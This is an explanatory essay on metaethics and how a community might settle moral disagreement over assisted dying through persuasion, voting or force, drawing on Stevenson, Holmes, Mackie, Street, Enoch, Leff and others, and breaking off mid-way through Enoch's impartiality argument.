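# Settling moral disagreement by persuasion, majority rule and force when there is no objective moral law

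## What it means to settle a moral disagreement

A moral disagreement is a conflict between people over what is good or bad, or over what someone ought to do. Standard examples include disagreements about capital punishment, abortion, meat-eating and euthanasia. The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, quoted at the start of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), observed that what one person thinks good, another thinks bad, and inferred that nothing is good or bad by nature. Many later philosophers and some jurists, including the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. in a 1918 essay, have also doubted that any moral law stands above human opinion. If they are right, people who disagree about values can persuade one another, vote or use force, but they have no higher authority to consult.

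How much persuasion, voting or force can settle depends on what the quarrel consists of, and on what counts as settling it. Take an invented community of 99 adults who live under one law. That law bans assisted dying, in which a doctor gives a patient who asks for it the means to end his or her life. The community has three options:

- **K**: keep the ban.
- **T**: allow assisted dying for the terminally ill.
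- **W**: allow it for anyone in lasting unbearable suffering, dying or not.

Each of the three options has sincere supporters, but only one can be the law. The 99 cannot each follow their own view, as two people with different tastes in food can. A supporter of K objects to anyone using T, so she gains little from being free not to use it herself.

### Realism, anti-realism and natural law

Moral realism is the view that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone believes or feels about them. A realist who supports K thinks that assisted dying would be wrong even if all 99 approved of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) starts from a weaker definition, on which moral claims purport to report facts and some of them are true; only some accounts add independence from human opinion. That independence matters for the 99, because someone who appeals to a moral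 law against her neighbours wants a law that does not depend on what they think. Realism does not by itself favour K, T or W, and each could have realist supporters.

Moral anti-realism is the denial of moral realism. It is a family of views, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sorts its members by what they say about moral judgements:

- Error theorists think that moral judgements aim at truth and always miss, much as an atheist thinks the sentence "God loves you" does.
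- Expressivists think that moral judgements do not aim at truth in the first place, because their job is to voice an attitude. A. J. Ayer, who held an early version, compared "Stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval.
- Others, including some constructivists, accept that there are moral facts but think that people make them, as people make prices. A diamond is carbon whatever anyone thinks. It is worth $1,000 only as long as people value it at that.

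An anti-realist need not be a sceptic, because on the third view people can know moral facts in much the same way that anyone can know what a diamond costs.

Relativism is the view that a moral claim is true or false only relative to some person or group. Relativists are usually anti-realists, but they can also be realists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that different castes have different duties because of how the universe objectively is. The relativism that matters to the 99 is the anti-realist sort, in which the standards come from the people who hold them.

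Natural law theory is a kind of moral realism, the view that a moral law holds for all people and that they can know it by reasoning from human nature or human goods. Its central figure is the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002), Aquinas held that God gives this law, that it binds all human beings by nature, and that everyone has at least a basic knowledge of it. Some recent writers, including Philippa Foot, keep most of this view but leave out God.

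A person can reject natural law, understood as a moral law that is part of human nature and that everyone can know, and still be a moral realist. A utilitarian may think it an objective fact that people ought to do whatever produces the most happiness. Her view requires neither a lawgiver nor a law that everybody already partly knows, so an argument against natural law could succeed without refuting it. Someone could even consistently hold that there are moral truths but that nobody is ever justified in believing any of them. Rejecting natural law is easily confused with rejecting realism, partly because some writers use "natural law" for any form of realism.

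### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

People can argue for a long time without deciding any of this, because much of what they argue about is not moral. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement in *Facts and Values* (1963). Disagreement in belief is a conflict over what is the case, which evidence could in principle resolve, as when two doctors differ over the cause of an illness. Disagreement in attitude is a conflict over what to favour or oppose. For example, two friends want to dine together, but one dislikes the restaurant the other has picked. They cannot both get what they want, even if neither is mistaken about anything.

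His main example is a wage dispute. A union representative says it is only right for the workers to get more pay, and the company's representative says they should get no more than they do. They disagree in attitude, since one favors higher wages and the other opposes them. They probably also disagree in belief, for example about how far the cost of living has risen or whether the company could pay more and still make a profit.

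Stevenson argued that attitudes govern the argument for two reasons. First, a fact is relevant only if it might change someone's attitude. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but irrelevant, since it is unlikely to change what either side wants now. Second, the argument ends when the two sides' attitudes agree. If the company comes to favor the higher wage, the union stops arguing, even if they still disagree about the cost of living. If they agree on every fact but the company still says no, neither will feel that the dispute is settled. They may look for more facts, appeal to each other's emotions, send the case to arbitration, or give up on peaceful means.

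A disagreement about what attitudes people hold is a factual dispute. Two of the 99 might both favour T but disagree about whether most of their neighbours do, and a poll could settle that. The difference between having an attitude and believing that someone has it also counts against a crude theory on which "assisted dying is wrong" only reports that the speaker disapproves of it. On that theory, a supporter of K and a supporter of W would each be saying something true about themselves, so they would not be disagreeing. On Stevenson's account they do disagree, because their attitudes cannot both be satisfied.

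Realists reject part of this account, because they think the part of a dispute that Stevenson assigned to attitude is at bottom another disagreement in belief, about a moral fact that at least one party has wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement, realists and expressivists can both accept that moral disputes typically come with clashing desires and are often caused by conflicting non-moral beliefs. Both can therefore separate the non-moral disagreement from the rest of a dispute, even if they disagree about what the rest is. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Epistemology*, describes the search for moral knowledge as a search for objective judgements, but he too thinks that moral convergence differs in kind from the convergence of beliefs in science, because people who must work out how to live together have to bring their motives into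 line.

### Sorting a real quarrel

Two people can disagree in their beliefs, their attitudes, both or neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates these combinations with two medical researchers. If both want to cure the same disease but disagree about whether a treatment works, they need a trial. If they agree that two treatments may each cure a different disease, but there is money for only one and they disagree about which to fund, a trial won't settle their disagreement.

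Stevenson's remark about relevance supplies a test for harder cases. Take each reason that someone gives, suppose that the facts behind it came out the other way, and ask whether she would then change her mind about the law. If she would, that part of the quarrel is factual. If she would not, the reason was not carrying the weight, and something else is. Whatever is left when she has granted every fact is the disagreement about values. Applied to the 99, the test gives roughly this:

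| Point in dispute | Kind | Why it matters to the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Can good palliative care relieve nearly all suffering near death? | Fact | If it can, T has much less to offer |
| Would old, ill or disabled people feel pressed to ask for death? | Fact | A common reason for K |
| How well can doctors predict that a patient will soon die? | Fact | T depends on it and W does not |
| Can doctors tell lasting suffering from suffering that will lift? | Fact | W depends on it |
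| Would passing T lead to W within some years? | Fact | It moves those who could live with T but not with W |
| Is it wrong in itself to help a person die who asks for it? | Value | If it is, the rest hardly matters |
| How much should a person's own choice about death count? | Value | The more it counts, the weaker the case for K |
| Does being near death matter, if the suffering is the same? | Value | It divides T from W |
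| Which is worse, a death that came of pressure or a life of suffering that the law prolonged? | Value | It decides how much risk to run when the facts stay unclear |

Some words people will use combine description with moral judgment. To call suffering "unbearable" is partly to describe how bad it is and partly to judge how much anyone should have to bear.

The sorting can also separate people who vote the same way. One supporter of K fears that sick people will feel like a burden and ask to die for their families' sake. Another agrees with Aquinas that killing the innocent is always wrong, and counts assisted dying as such a killing. Solid evidence that safeguards prevent the pressure might persuade the first to support T. More studies would not persuade the second, because his objection does not depend on whether safeguards work.

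Nobody can say in advance how many value questions will remain. Some realists expect few, because they think people share fundamental principles and differ mainly over non-moral facts. Others accept that some moral disagreements are about the fundamental principles themselves. Philosophers call a disagreement "radical" if it would persist even among people who had the evidence, reasoned well and were free of bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement treats confident estimates of how much existing disagreement is radical as premature, in part because there is no settled list of what counts as a failure of reasoning. For example, the estimate depends on whether an emotional reaction to a deathbed counts as a distortion or as a way of noticing something. Stevenson claimed only that it is logically possible for two people to share every belief and still clash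 in attitude.

### Agreement, decision and acceptance

Whether the 99 have settled their dispute after arguing and voting depends on which of three things "settled" means. *Agreement* means that the parties come to hold the same view. A *decision* means that the community chooses one option and puts it into effect, though views still differ. *Acceptance* means that those who lost comply and stop contesting the result, for reasons other than fear alone. A community that complies only because it fears the police has a decision and obedience, but not acceptance.

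Agreement, decision and acceptance can each occur without the others. Two sisters have agreement without a decision if both think their father should no longer drive, but he goes on driving because neither can face taking his keys. An arbitrator's wage ruling is a decision without agreement or acceptance if the company goes to court to overturn it and the workers walk out because they think the wage is too low. Acceptance alone is rarer, but old customs come close. The shops in a village may always have closed on Sundays, though no one ever chose this. Many villagers would rather they opened, but they shop on Saturday and don't press for a change.

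In politics, the most common kind of settlement is one in which a decision is made and people accept it without agreeing. In Stevenson's arbitration case, the union and the company still want different wages, but they share the attitude that even a strongly adverse ruling would be better than a continued impasse. Agreement about procedure can substitute for agreement about substance as long as both sides still prefer the ruling to the deadlock.

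None of this makes the result correct. All 99 could come to favour T, enact it and live with it contentedly, and a realist could still say they had got it wrong. Anti-realists would assess the result in different ways. An error theorist thinks no moral verdict was ever true, so there was nothing to get right. Someone who thinks people make moral facts can ask whether T fits the standards the community actually holds. Any anti-realist can also point to a factual mistake. If the 99 chose T because they believed doctors can reliably tell who has six months to live, and doctors cannot, then they were wrong about what doctors can do, whether or not there is a moral law.

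Being correct is also different from having the right to impose the result. Nagel observes that a reason for a moral belief may be good enough for a person to live by, yet unfit to justify what officials do in the name of a public with widely different convictions. A decision has legitimacy when it is rightful to impose it on people who disagree. A supporter of K may be certain, and even correct, that assisted dying is wrong, but she still owes the other 98 some reason why her certainty should bind them.

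### The order of steps

The 99 could go about their dispute in many ways, but some questions are better asked before others.

1. Look for a moral law to appeal to. If there is one and everyone can come to know it, most of what remains is teaching and applying it.
2. If there is none, or none that the others will recognise, decide whether to stand firm or compromise. The lack of a higher law does not obviously favour either.
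3. Persuade, beginning with the questions of fact, where evidence can do some of the work.
4. Vote on what persuasion has left open. With three options on the table the community must first choose a voting rule, and the choice of rule can change the winner.
5. Enforce the result against those who will not comply, and find out how many of the losers accept it and how many are merely afraid.
6. Instruct any powerful system that will act for everyone. If the community hands its medical services to an AI system, somebody has to tell that system whose values to act on when a patient asks it for help to die.

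## Is there a moral law to appeal to?

A supporter of K who says assisted dying breaks the moral law is appealing to an authority that the other 98 did not create and cannot repeal. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., who sat on the US Supreme Court from 1902 to 1932, thought no such authority exists. He said so most directly in his short 1918 essay *Natural Law*, which is available online from Teaching American History.

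### Holmes's case against natural law

Holmes began with a diagnosis. The knight in a romance is not content if you agree that his lady is a nice girl. You must admit that she is the best God ever made, or fight him. Holmes thought that jurists who look for laws valid everywhere have the same craving for a superlative. Explaining why people want a moral law does not show that there isn't one, however, and his case depends more on four other claims:

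1. What people most love and revere comes mainly from early associations. Holmes loved granite rocks and barberry bushes because he grew up among them. Someone who sees how his own preferences arose can see that other people will be just as dogmatic about something else.
2. The needs of social life yield only conditional rules. People wish to live. To live they must eat, and in practice they must live with others, which has further conditions. Reason can tell someone what she must do if she wants to go on living, but Holmes saw no prior duty behind the "if".
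3. A legal right amounts to a prediction. If a man has a right to his house, the state will use force against anyone who takes it. Talk of the right adds no more to this than talk of gravitation adds to a description of how bodies move.
4. Nobody can argue a person out of a deep preference, any more than into liking a glass of beer. When such preferences clash badly enough, people try to kill each other, and they can do so while admitting that the other man's grounds are as good as their own.

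Holmes accepted that people feel they have duties. In his account, they follow rules because their neighbours threaten to "put the screws on" them, and in time they come to approve of the rules and talk about rights. He thought even the right to life gives way whenever the dominant power in a community believes its interest requires this, as in war. He remembered a tender-hearted judge who would have closed a ship's hatch to save the cargo from a fire, even knowing that a man below would suffocate.

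Conditional rules can settle part of the disagreement among the 99. Holmes thought that any society we would call civilised needs some protection for the person, so all 99 have a reason to want a law against murder. But they could live together under K, T or W, so the conditions of social life don't determine which of the three to adopt.

Holmes recalled that in his youth he used to define truth as the majority vote of whichever nation "could lick all others". In his hostile account, *Oliver Wendell Holmes, Jr. and the Natural Law*, Bradley Watson takes this to mean that the morality of even the greatest struggles depends entirely on who wins. By 1918 Holmes stood by the remark only in part. He thought it correct insofar as it implied that our *test* of truth is a present or imagined future majority in favour of our view. If he thought he was sitting at a table and the other people in the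 room disagreed, he would suspect that something was wrong with him. He expected opinion about the First World War to depend a good deal on who won it, but that prediction leaves open who was right. Because the majority can be imagined, a lone supporter of W can appeal to the people she thinks will agree with her in fifty years. Watson's complaint is still fair in one respect, because Holmes could call that future majority mistaken only by appealing to more opinion.

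### Natural law theory and George's reply

Natural law theory is more careful than Holmes suggested when he described jurists who believe in it as naive people who mistake the familiar for the universal. Robert George (2003) explains in *Holmes on Natural Law* that, for Thomas Aquinas, natural law is a body of principles that give people reasons to act or to hold back. Lawmakers derive human law from these principles in two ways. Some laws, such as bans on murder and theft, follow from the principles much as a theorem follows from axioms. Other laws fill in what the principles leave open. For example, unregulated driving kills people, so a community needs traffic rules, but several schemes would work, and someone with authority has to choose one. Aquinas called such a choice a *determinatio*, and drivers ought to obey it partly because someone with authority made it. A follower of Aquinas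 among the 99 might think that K follows directly from the principle against killing, while the penalty for breaking it is for the community to choose.

The legal philosopher John Finnis gave the theory its best-known modern form in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He listed seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He called them basic because each is worth having for its own sake, and people grasp this without inferring it from anything else. Moral rules come from working out how to pursue these goods reasonably. One of Finnis's rules is never to choose to act directly against a basic good. Since life is on the list, he rejects euthanasia even for a patient who asks for it. A supporter of W could accept all seven goods and still reject that rule, because she may think that a person can have sufficient reason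 to end her own life even though life is good.

Holmes charged natural lawyers with inferring that a practice is right because it is familiar. George denies that they do this, and cites Leo Strauss, who thought that the variety of moral opinion first led philosophers to look for natural law. Holmes also warned that people have been sure of many things that were false. George agrees, but thinks that this applies to sceptics too. He contrasts Aquinas, who set out more than 10,000 objections to his own positions in a single work, with Holmes, who was confident enough to uphold a compulsory sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927).

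His main argument is that Holmes refutes himself:

1. Holmes put forward his scepticism as true, or at least as better supported than its rivals.
2. He thought that people ought therefore to accept it, even if they would rather believe in natural law.
3. So he treated truth as a reason that holds whatever people want.
4. A reason that holds whatever people want is an objective value, and Holmes denied that there were any.

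George agrees that a person who dislikes beer has no reason to like it, but he says a person who dislikes a truth still has a reason to believe it.

Holmes could reply that he was writing for readers who already care about truth, which would make his "ought" conditional like the others. He did remark that his points would be commonplaces to those who agreed with him, and that he would seem to the rest to be ignoring the foundations of thought. But this reply implies that someone who doesn't care about truth makes no mistake when she ignores the evidence, which many people will find hard to accept. Even if George is right, he has shown only that knowledge is objectively valuable, and that is not the value in dispute. It gives the 99 a reason to find out how well doctors can predict death, but they would still have to decide what to do with the answer.

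### From "is" to "ought"

Someone who hopes to read the moral law off human nature also has to answer an argument from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume:

1. The conclusion of a valid argument cannot make a kind of claim that appears nowhere in its premises.
2. Facts about nature, including human nature, contain no claims about what anyone ought to do.
3. So nobody can derive what people ought to do from facts about nature alone.

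John Sanders, in *Castles Made of Sand*, imagines a philosopher who tries to discover a moral law by collecting facts. He learns that people who fall from the Tower of Pisa usually die, that most people want to live, and that the species would probably die out if they stopped wanting to. After collecting a great many such facts, he can conclude that dropping people from the tower usually frustrates their desires, and that most people, himself included, think it wrong. He still hasn't shown that it *is* wrong, although Sanders has no doubt that it is. The 99 would be in the same position if they settled every factual question about assisted dying. To get from the facts to a moral law, they would need a further premise, such as that people ought to relieve suffering when the sufferer asks.

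Realists can accept all of this. Hume's argument shows that people cannot infer moral truths from natural facts alone, but it leaves open whether there are moral truths and whether people can learn them another way. Finnis accepts the gap between natural facts and moral truths, and starts from goods whose value he thinks people grasp directly. Sanders objects that when someone honestly challenges a basic principle, the natural lawyer can only reply that the challenger is irrational or blind. This does not refute Finnis's view, because all justification has to stop somewhere. But an appeal to what is evident is least useful in the disputes where people want a moral law, because the two sides in those disputes don't find the same things evident.

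Sanders thinks that morality is independent of human law and that ethics may be as objective as natural science. But he rejects the idea that a few axioms are simply true by nature.

### Mackie on variety and strangeness

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie went further, and argued in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that there are no objective values at all. His argument from relativity runs roughly as follows:

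1. Moral codes vary between societies, between periods, and between groups within one society.
2. The hypothesis that codes reflect ways of life explains this better than the hypothesis that they express perceptions of objective values, most of them badly distorted.
3. So the variation counts against objective values.

Mackie thought, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. Scientists disagree too, but he attributed that to inadequate evidence.

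According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral disagreement, this explanation is neutral about whether moral facts exist. People might approve of monogamy because they practise it, and it might also be objectively good. But Mackie can claim that nobody needs moral facts to explain why people hold their moral views. That would weaken the case for realism without refuting it. For example, some realists argue from the growing agreement that slavery is wrong, and they would lose that support if changing ways of life explained the agreement equally well.

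Realists also have other explanations for the variety of moral views. In *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, David Enoch (2008) mentions that moral questions are complicated, that people reason carelessly and find it hard to imagine other lives, and above all that they have interests at stake. The philosophers Peter Singer and Peter Unger believe that people ought to give almost all their money to famine relief. If they are right, it is easy to see why nearly everyone disagrees, because agreeing would mean either giving up most of one's belongings or admitting to being a terrible person. Mathematicians rarely face such a choice, so self-interest could also explain why people disagree more about morals than about mathematics.

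This may well cover many quarrels over property and privilege. It fits assisted dying less well, because all 99 will die, few know how, and most could one day be the patient who wants help dying or the one who feels pressured to accept it.

Mackie's second argument, from "queerness", concerns what moral facts would have to be like:

1. An objective value would give a reason to act to anyone who recognised it, whatever that person happened to want.
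2. Nothing else in the world is like that, and people would need a special faculty, unlike any of their other ways of knowing, to detect it.
3. So there is good reason to doubt that objective values exist.

A common reply is that reasons for belief also seem independent of what we want. If good evidence shows that doctors cannot tell who has six months to live, a supporter of T ought to believe it, however inconvenient she finds it. Anyone who rejects moral reasons as too strange should therefore reject reasons for belief too, including any reason to believe Mackie's conclusion. This is close to George's argument against Holmes, and a determined sceptic can respond in the same way, by treating reasons for belief as conditional on wanting the truth.

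Enoch instead argues that people cannot sincerely deliberate about what to do without believing that there are truths about it. He thinks that needing a belief in order to deliberate is as good a reason to hold it as needing it to explain events. He also has a separate argument for realism, based on impartiality in conflicts. Other realists, the naturalists, deny that moral facts are strange, because they think these are natural facts, perhaps about what makes people's lives go well. But they have to explain why such facts should move someone who doesn't care about them.

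### Street's evolutionary dilemma

Suppose that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Realists still have to explain how people could have come to know them. Sharon Street pressed this point in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006):

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. For example, nearly everyone thinks they have reason to care for their children.
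2. Either this influence has some relation to the independent moral truths, or it has none.
3. If it has none, our values could match the truths only by a remarkable coincidence, and most of them are probably wrong.
4. If it has some relation, realists must say that selection favoured ancestors who perceived moral truths. Biologists have a simpler explanation, which is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants.
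5. So realists must choose between scepticism and bad science.

Street concluded that values depend on the attitudes of the people who hold them. Her dilemma would arise even if all 99 agreed, because natural selection could have given them all the same mistake. Enoch thinks the most serious challenge to his own kind of realism is the general problem of explaining why people's moral beliefs should correlate with independent moral truths.

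In a later paper, Enoch suggested how people's values could match moral truths even if none of their ancestors perceived a moral fact. Suppose that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushes creatures towards valuing survival and whatever promotes it, so their values would tend to line up with the truth. The only coincidence would be that selection favours something good. The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a moral truth to show that people can know moral truths. Realists answer that nobody can defend eyesight without relying on the senses either. But people can check their eyesight against touch, instruments and successful predictions, and it is less clear what they could check their values against.

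The dilemma favours neither side in the dispute over assisted dying. If evolution explains away the horror of killing that motivates some supporters of K, it also explains away the sympathy for suffering people that motivates supporters of W.

### The argument from disagreement

Many people think that moral disagreement alone is enough to refute realism. Enoch could not find one argument behind this thought, so he separated about ten and judged each of them:

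| Where the argument starts | What Enoch makes of it |
|---|---|
| It is arrogant to tell another culture that it is wrong | This may be a reason not to say so, but it is not evidence about what is true |
| The ancient Greeks accepted slavery and we do not | One side may simply be mistaken |
| If there were moral truths, they would be self-evident | Realists can deny this, though they then owe another account of moral knowledge |
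| Ways of life explain moral opinions better than moral facts do | It has some force, but interests and errors explain much of the variety too |
| Moral opinion does not converge as science does | This removes one argument for realism and leaves the others |
| People with very different standards may not mean the same thing by "wrong" | Realists need a theory of moral language, but they would need one even if everybody agreed |
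| People's motives differ too much for one "ought" to apply to all of them | It assumes that duties depend on motives, which realists reject |
| There is no agreed method for settling moral disputes | This is more disagreement, so it adds no new argument |
| Two people could disagree morally without either making a mistake in reasoning | Realists need not grant that neither has made a mistake |
| Nobody can explain how we would know independent moral facts | It is serious, but disagreement has only a small part in it |

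The argument about people who make no mistake deserves a closer look, because it turns on radical disagreement:

1. Some moral disagreements would persist between people who had all the evidence, reasoned well and were free of bias.
2. If a moral question had an objective answer, such people would converge on it.
3. So at least those questions have no objective answer.

Enoch's reply uses an example from arithmetic. Joan and John are both intelligent and careful, but they do the same long calculation and get different results. We conclude that one of them made a mistake, even if we cannot say where, rather than that the calculation has no answer. Suppose that Dana thinks the state should criminalise certain drugs and Dan thinks it should not, and neither shows any sign of poor reasoning. A realist can treat their disagreement as evidence that one of them has made a mistake. Anyone who insists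 that neither has is assuming that the question has no correct answer, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

The important difference is that Joan and John can check each other's work and will usually find the mistake, whereas Dan and Dana may go on disagreeing for years. Enoch admits that someone who starts out undecided about realism should give apparently faultless disagreement some weight. He also thinks realists need to explain why it looks faultless. So the argument has some force, though little against a convinced realist.

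Researchers have looked for actual moral disagreements that would remain even if both sides knew all the facts. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett studied why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they traced the difference to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults. Many settlers in the South descended from herders, for whom a reputation for retaliation helped prevent cattle theft. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argued that Northerners and Southerners might well still disagree about such violence if they were fully informed, since neither side seems to have missed any fact. They were right to be tentative, because nobody has shown that the two sides would still disagree after thinking hard about whether their moral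 beliefs fit together, and some realists consider it a failure of reasoning not to do this. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it too early to give up on agreement, since people have pursued ethics without religious constraints for only a short time.

Disagreement may also give people reason to doubt their own views, even if there is a right answer. Sarah McGrath holds that a person does not know something if others deny it and she has no more reason to think that they are wrong than that she is. On this principle, a supporter of K who regards a supporter of W as equally informed and thoughtful does not know that assisted dying is wrong. The principle is controversial, and it does not cast doubt on what almost everyone accepts, such as that pain is bad. But it does not depend on what perfect reasoners would think, so it is easier to apply to real people like the 99.

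A final difficulty with arguing from disagreement to anti-realism is that intelligent philosophers disagree about that argument too. As Enoch notes, if disagreement among careful people shows that there is no truth of the matter, then there is no truth about whether the argument works.

### Leff's question

None of these arguments proves that there is no moral law. But a supporter of K who defeats them all has shown only that a right answer is possible, and her neighbours may still ask why she should be the one to say what it is. Arthur Leff, a law professor at Yale, raised this question in *Unspeakable Ethics, Unnatural Law* (1979). He thought someone could reply "sez who?" to any statement that people ought to do something.

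Leff argued that only an evaluator whom nobody else could evaluate could adequately answer the question of who says an act is wrong. God, if he exists, would be such an evaluator, because his saying that something is wrong would make it wrong. No human has this power. If each person's conscience is the final authority, nobody has the standing to settle a conflict between two people's consciences. If the majority is the authority, someone can ask why the larger number should bind the smaller. If a constitution is the authority, someone can ask what gave its writers the right to bind others. Leff took no pleasure in this conclusion. He ended by insisting that some things, such as napalming babies, are plainly bad, but admitted that someone could still ask who says so.

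Realists reject his starting point. They think that cruelty is wrong because of what it does to its victims and that, like arithmetic, this does not depend on anyone's authority. The natural law that George defends also consists of reasons, which nobody has to issue. An older objection, from Plato's *Euthyphro*, is that God's commands cannot be the basis of morality. If God forbids cruelty because it is wrong, it was wrong already, and if it is wrong only because he forbids it, he could have made it right by commanding it.

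These replies are effective against Leff's claim about truth, but they do much less to answer his question as the 99 would ask it. Even if a moral truth needs no author, a law does, and someone has to decide what the moral truth is before the police can enforce it.

### Constructivism as a middle position

Constructivists try to answer Leff without God and without independent moral facts. They think that moral truths exist, but that these truths are the results of a procedure or follow from a point of view that people already occupy. They differ about which:

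- John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it.
- T. M. Scanlon thinks that an act is wrong if it breaks the principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together.
- Christine Korsgaard looks for principles that anyone must accept in order to act at all.
- Street starts from each person's own values and asks what follows from them once that person has corrected her factual mistakes and inconsistencies.

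If any of these views is right, people can be wrong about morality. A person or a majority can misjudge what others could reasonably reject, or fail to see what their own values imply. Constructivists also avoid much of the trouble that Mackie and Street raise for realists, because they posit no strange entities and no independent truths that evolution might have led us to miss. If someone asks what gives morality its authority, constructivists can answer that the person's own careful reasoning does.

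The answer works only for people who accept its starting point. Someone who does not care whether others could reasonably reject his principles will not be persuaded by Scanlon's test. Korsgaard hopes to reach even him, since he has to act. Enoch objects that this person could ask why he should care about being an "agent" in her sense, rather than something very similar that her principles do not apply to. On Street's view, we may be able to tell a person whose values are consistent and cruel only that the rest of us will oppose him.

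A constructivist among the 99 could rule out some laws. A law that let relatives order the death of someone who wanted to live would clearly fail Scanlon's test, because nobody who might be the patient would accept it. The test is much less decisive about K, T and W. A person with a painful and lasting illness can object to K, and also to T if she is not dying. A disabled person who fears pressure to ask for death can object to W. To decide whose objection is reasonable, the 99 would have to compare a death that resulted from pressure with a life of suffering that the law prolonged, which is one of the value questions that already divided them. Constructivism can give them a shared way to argue, as long as they want one, but it may not give them a unique answer.

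### What philosophers think

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey asked professional philosophers "Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 who answered accepted or leaned towards realism, 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism, and the rest gave some other answer. A more detailed question, which 1,024 people answered, produced these figures:

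| View of morality | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | 27% |
| Constructivism | 21% |
| Expressivism | 11% |
| Error theory | 5% |
| Other | 18% |

Non-naturalists, such as Enoch, are realists who think that moral facts are not a kind of natural fact. The figures add up to more than 100% because people could endorse more than one view.

The survey also bears on Leff. Of the philosophers who took it, 1,067 favoured moral realism and 335 favoured theism, so even if every theist was a realist, about two-thirds of the realists were not theists. Most of these non-theist realists presumably think moral truth does not need God.

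One could reasonably take the 62% as a warning against treating anti-realism as the obvious view of educated people, but not as proof of realism. For *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) invited 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Outside six mainly English-speaking countries, they invited only people who publish in English, and they acknowledge a bias towards the concerns of analytic philosophy. They also decline to claim that the results are a guide to the truth, because it is not clear that philosophers tend to converge on it. Realists have a further reason for caution, because if moral truth does not depend on what people think, most philosophers can be wrong about whether it exists.

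The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that the answer would make much difference to politics. The PhilPapers survey offers some support for his view. When it asked philosophers about theories of right and wrong, 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology (roughly, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do) and 31% consequentialism (the view that only results matter). If the 99 asked these philosophers, most would say that there are moral truths, but no theory of what those truths are would win a majority.

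## What follows if there is no moral law: compromise, tolerance or standing firm

Suppose a supporter of K concludes that there is no moral law independent of human opinion. She still hates the idea of doctors helping patients to die, and many of her neighbours still want T or W. She might now think that she must tolerate their view, that she must compromise with them, or that she may go on opposing them as before. None of these conclusions follows from anti-realism alone, because they concern what she ought to do or may do, and anti-realism is a claim about what moral judgements are.

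### Why tolerance does not follow

Many people reason that if no values are objectively correct, nobody has any business imposing hers on anyone else. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Interlude*, a short chapter from his 1972 introduction to ethics, called the popular form of this view vulgar relativism, and thought it possibly the most absurd view in moral philosophy. It combines three claims:

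1. "Right" can only mean "right for a given society".
2. A practice is right for a society if it helps that society to function or survive.
3. So it is wrong for people in one society to condemn or interfere with the values of another.

The third claim is supposed to bind every society, whatever its own standards are, so it uses "wrong" in a sense that the first claim rules out. Williams's example is human sacrifice among the Ashanti of West Africa. The relativist says that sacrifice was right for the Ashanti and concludes that outsiders were wrong to interfere. But his theory allows him to say only that staying out was useful to the outsiders' own society, which isn't what he meant and may well be false.

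The second claim also faces the problem of what to count as a society. A society defined by its values trivially cannot survive losing them, but one defined as some people and their descendants usually can. Williams complained that some Welsh nationalists talked as if forgetting Welsh would literally kill people. Social scientists might discover something in between, for example that losing a custom would leave people alive but uprooted and hopeless. This would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to interfere, but it would not settle whether they should.

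Relativism helps the 99 even less. Supporters of K and supporters of W could each call themselves a society with its own standards. The relativist would then tell each group to leave the other alone, which they cannot do while they share one law.

Williams also considered what people should do when they meet a practice they find inhuman. The soldiers who went to Mexico with Cortés were horrified by the Aztec temples where priests sacrificed human beings. Williams thought it absurd to call this reaction merely parochial, since it showed that the soldiers saw the Aztecs as men and not as wild animals. The objection that the Spaniards had no right to be in Mexico is itself a non-relative moral judgement, and it doesn't settle what they should have done once they were there. A burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody is not obliged to stand by just because he is trespassing.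 Williams accepted that many people have interfered in other societies without understanding them, and often with more brutality than they were trying to stop. He denied only that the nature of morality itself forbids interference.

An anti-realist can still favour tolerance and try to persuade others to favour it too, but she cannot treat it as the neutral position that remains when all other values have gone. In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch suggests that people can do justice to the importance of tolerance only if they accept that morality is objective, since anyone who thinks intolerance is wrong seems committed to that claim being objective. This argument is inconclusive, because expressivists have their own account of what a person does when she calls intolerance wrong. But Enoch is right that realists need not be intolerant. A realist can believe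 both that there is a correct answer about assisted dying and that she ought to listen patiently to people who have got it wrong. Even if belief in objective morality made people dangerous, that would not be a reason to think it false, though it would be a reason to keep quiet about it.

### Enoch's argument from impartiality

Enoch thinks that many anti-realists have the opposite problem, because their view would require them to compromise when they plainly should not. His argument relies on comparing three kinds of conflict:

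- Two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one wants to see a film and the other wants to play tennis. They should toss a coin or take turns. If one of them insisted on the film, she would be treating her preference as more important just because it was hers.
- Two people have to defuse a bomb. One correctly believes that they should cut the red wire. The other wants to cut the blue wire, which would set the bomb off. The first person should not agree to toss a coin.
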